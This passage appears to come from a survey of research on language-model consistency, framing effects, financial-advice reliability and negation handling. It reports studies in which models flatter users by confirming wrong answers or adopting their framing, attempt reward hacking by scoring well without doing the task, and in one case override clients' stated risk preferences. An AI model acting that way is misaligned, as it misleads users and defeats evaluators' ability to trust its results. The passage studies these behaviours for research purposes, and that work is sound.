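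This method trains the model on its own answers to the plain question, so it can't correct mistakes in those answers. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model consistently unsafe and might teach it to ignore too much of the prompt.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether training a model to be consistent can entrench its faults. They trained open models to have certain faults, then applied seven consistency methods. Only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy, in which the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a calculation, while 63% of runs reduced reward hacking, meaning attempts to score well without doing the task. One method, matching activations, lowered reward hacking by an average of 55.2 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 18.8.

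The difference probably arose because the sycophantic replies followed one rigid pattern of praise and agreement, which the training spread to more situations, while the attempts at reward hacking varied greatly. The model's earlier training also mattered. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but had almost no net effect in the versions already trained as assistants. The two studies are compatible, since Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models whose plain answers were mostly sound.

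Training on some wordings may also fail to carry over to others. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets with several wordings per task, then tested them on 11 datasets of new kinds of task. The best method raised the smaller Llama model's score on its worst wordings from 0.210 to 0.363, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. Yet with every method, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40–57% of performance. Adding a penalty for inconsistent answers rarely worked better than training on varied wordings alone. For the Llama models, the penalty made answers more consistent on the kinds of task used in training, but not on new kinds.

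Liao and colleagues also found that further training and clearer rules each improved consistency in the tests of judges with one rule or 57. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

### Why consistency is not validity

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, shows how a model can become steadier without judging better. The researchers had the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model write eight arguments about each of 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, based on an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments that won.

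The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions, and compared this training with putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options are reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Model sides with both parties to a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
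| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

The rise in accepted framing from 5.2% to 7.5% is small, and the model scored its own replies. But when the 31-billion-parameter model rescored them, the rise was 4.3 points. The trend is clearer with the four examples, which almost eliminated the flips but made the model accept the user's framing more than five times as often.

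Reordering the options can't detect this problem, because it leaves the user's premises in place. If someone asks whether to confront a selfish sister or cut off contact, swapping the options still leaves the sister described as selfish. A model that relies on that description can give the same advice both times, even if the sister did nothing wrong. Comparing a model's answers with each other measures consistency but not validity, which depends on something outside the answers, such as the facts of the quarrel or the accepted moral of a fable.

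The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the nearest available premise, which is the user's. They didn't test this explanation, and they trained only one small model. The gain in consistency was limited to certain tasks. When the model compared arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

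### Removing the effect of framing

A different approach is to remove the influence of framing from the activations while the model runs. In May 2026, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a benchmark of moral, medical, legal and family decisions with two options each. They reframed the cases by emphasizing certain values, stressing short-term or long-term consequences, or making the language more vivid. Their remedy, called VALIGN, combines three changes:

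- a standing instruction to rely on core values and ignore urgency, vividness and emotional pull
- a steering vector made from the model's activations when asked which values guide its decisions
- the removal of four directions along which the time and vividness framings had shifted the activations most

The removal works much as it did in the white-box audit of gender and race. The researchers compared VALIGN with no remedy and with a plain instruction to judge objectively:

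| Model | Flip rate without VALIGN | Flip rate with VALIGN | Instruction to be objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% | 53.1% |

Telling the models to be objective made their judgments less steady. Unrelated answers to a two-option question would differ about half the time, so this instruction seems to have disrupted the models' decisions altogether. With VALIGN, the models' answers changed about as often as ordinary paraphrases changed them without it.

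Some of the framings also change what a reader would reasonably infer. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator who saw only the second description would have less reason to delete the post. A lower flip rate on such cases could mean the model has learned to ignore useful information.

### Asking the user a question

Sometimes the input is relevant but unreliable. A financial adviser should consider how much risk a client is willing to take, but people don't answer that question the same way every time. The October 2026 audit in *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that offered four answers to this question. When asked again two years later, 41% of households chose a different answer. Some had probably changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between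 the two interviews.

Bakshi and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the profiles of 800 of these households and asked what share of their savings to put in stocks. They changed only the risk answer, from the household's first to its second. The recommended share moved by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose two answers differed. Repeating the same prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

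Advice should respond to the risk answer, but less strongly if the answer is unreliable. The two answers had a correlation of 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth predicted 21% of the variation in them. A standard formula from psychological testing gives the weight that a new answer deserves on top of those facts:

weight = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

A one-level change in the answer should therefore move the estimate of the client's attitude by about a third of a level. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. That conclusion assumes that most of the changes in the answers were noise, and that the models respond fully to an answer when told it is very reliable. If the true reliability were 0.8, six of the models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the standard.

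The researchers then tested two remedies on 200 households. In one scripted case, the client's answer was one level away from their previous answer because they had picked the wrong statement. In another, the client had changed their answer deliberately. The models either advised at once, first received a note that such answers are unreliable, or first read an exchange in which the adviser asked about the change and the client explained it.

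| Method | Swing after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | 33.5 points | 33.5 points |
| Note that answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | about 17 points |
| One clarifying question | 1.9 points | about 38 points |

The note halved the response to both mistakes and real changes. When the researchers used the households' real survey answers instead of scripted ones, the note also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, overriding that preference. The clarifying question nearly eliminated the response to mistakes and kept the response to a deliberate change.

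This is a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and the scripted clients knew exactly what they meant and said so. Real clients may be unsure, and a deployed model would first have to notice that something needs clarifying. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as having the conversation. Asking for clarification also offers little protection against manipulation, because someone who wants a certain verdict can confirm a misleading statement.

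### When a model is too stable

A model that ignores irrelevant wording may also ignore a "not" or a new fact. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these replies may be charitable readings of the question, since people rarely ask what isn't a country's capital.

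The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. A wide decision margin, which keeps typos from changing a verdict, can therefore also keep the verdict the same when it should reverse. Yoon and colleagues found that, inside the models, a "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a favored alternative, but not enough to change the answer if the original has strong support. The researchers reduced these failures by training models to shift their preferences further when they had been more confident, which is almost the opposite of consistency training.

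The same weakness affects moral judgments. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tested how 16 models handle negation in moral dilemmas, and all of them were more inconsistent than sampling noise would explain. On the paper's index of sensitivity to negation, where lower is better, Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. Reasoning can help because it gives the model a chance to notice a "not" that it missed.

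*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model that gave the same generic reply to every case would score as perfectly invariant on a test with only irrelevant changes. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, therefore proposes that they ignore a user's background only where it is irrelevant to the task. Someone has to decide when it is irrelevant before training begins, because a model trained to ignore a patient's gender in every diagnosis would also ignore it where it matters.

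A better test includes changes that should alter the verdict and reports the two flip rates separately. Suppose three models judge the same cases:

| Model | Flips after irrelevant changes | Flips after relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 0% | 0% |
| Decides at random | 50% | 50% |
| Responds mainly to the facts | 4% | 85% |

A model that always approves would win if models were judged by the first column alone. The relevant changes, such as replacing a strict safety policy with a lenient one, need to be large enough that most informed people would expect a different verdict.

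For open questions, a tester can check whether a model's verdict changes in the right direction without deciding which verdict is right. In the chemical-leak dilemma, people may disagree about whether the agent should wait for the lawyers, but hardly anyone would think that a larger leak is a reason to stay silent. A model that reports the small leak but not the large one has therefore failed.
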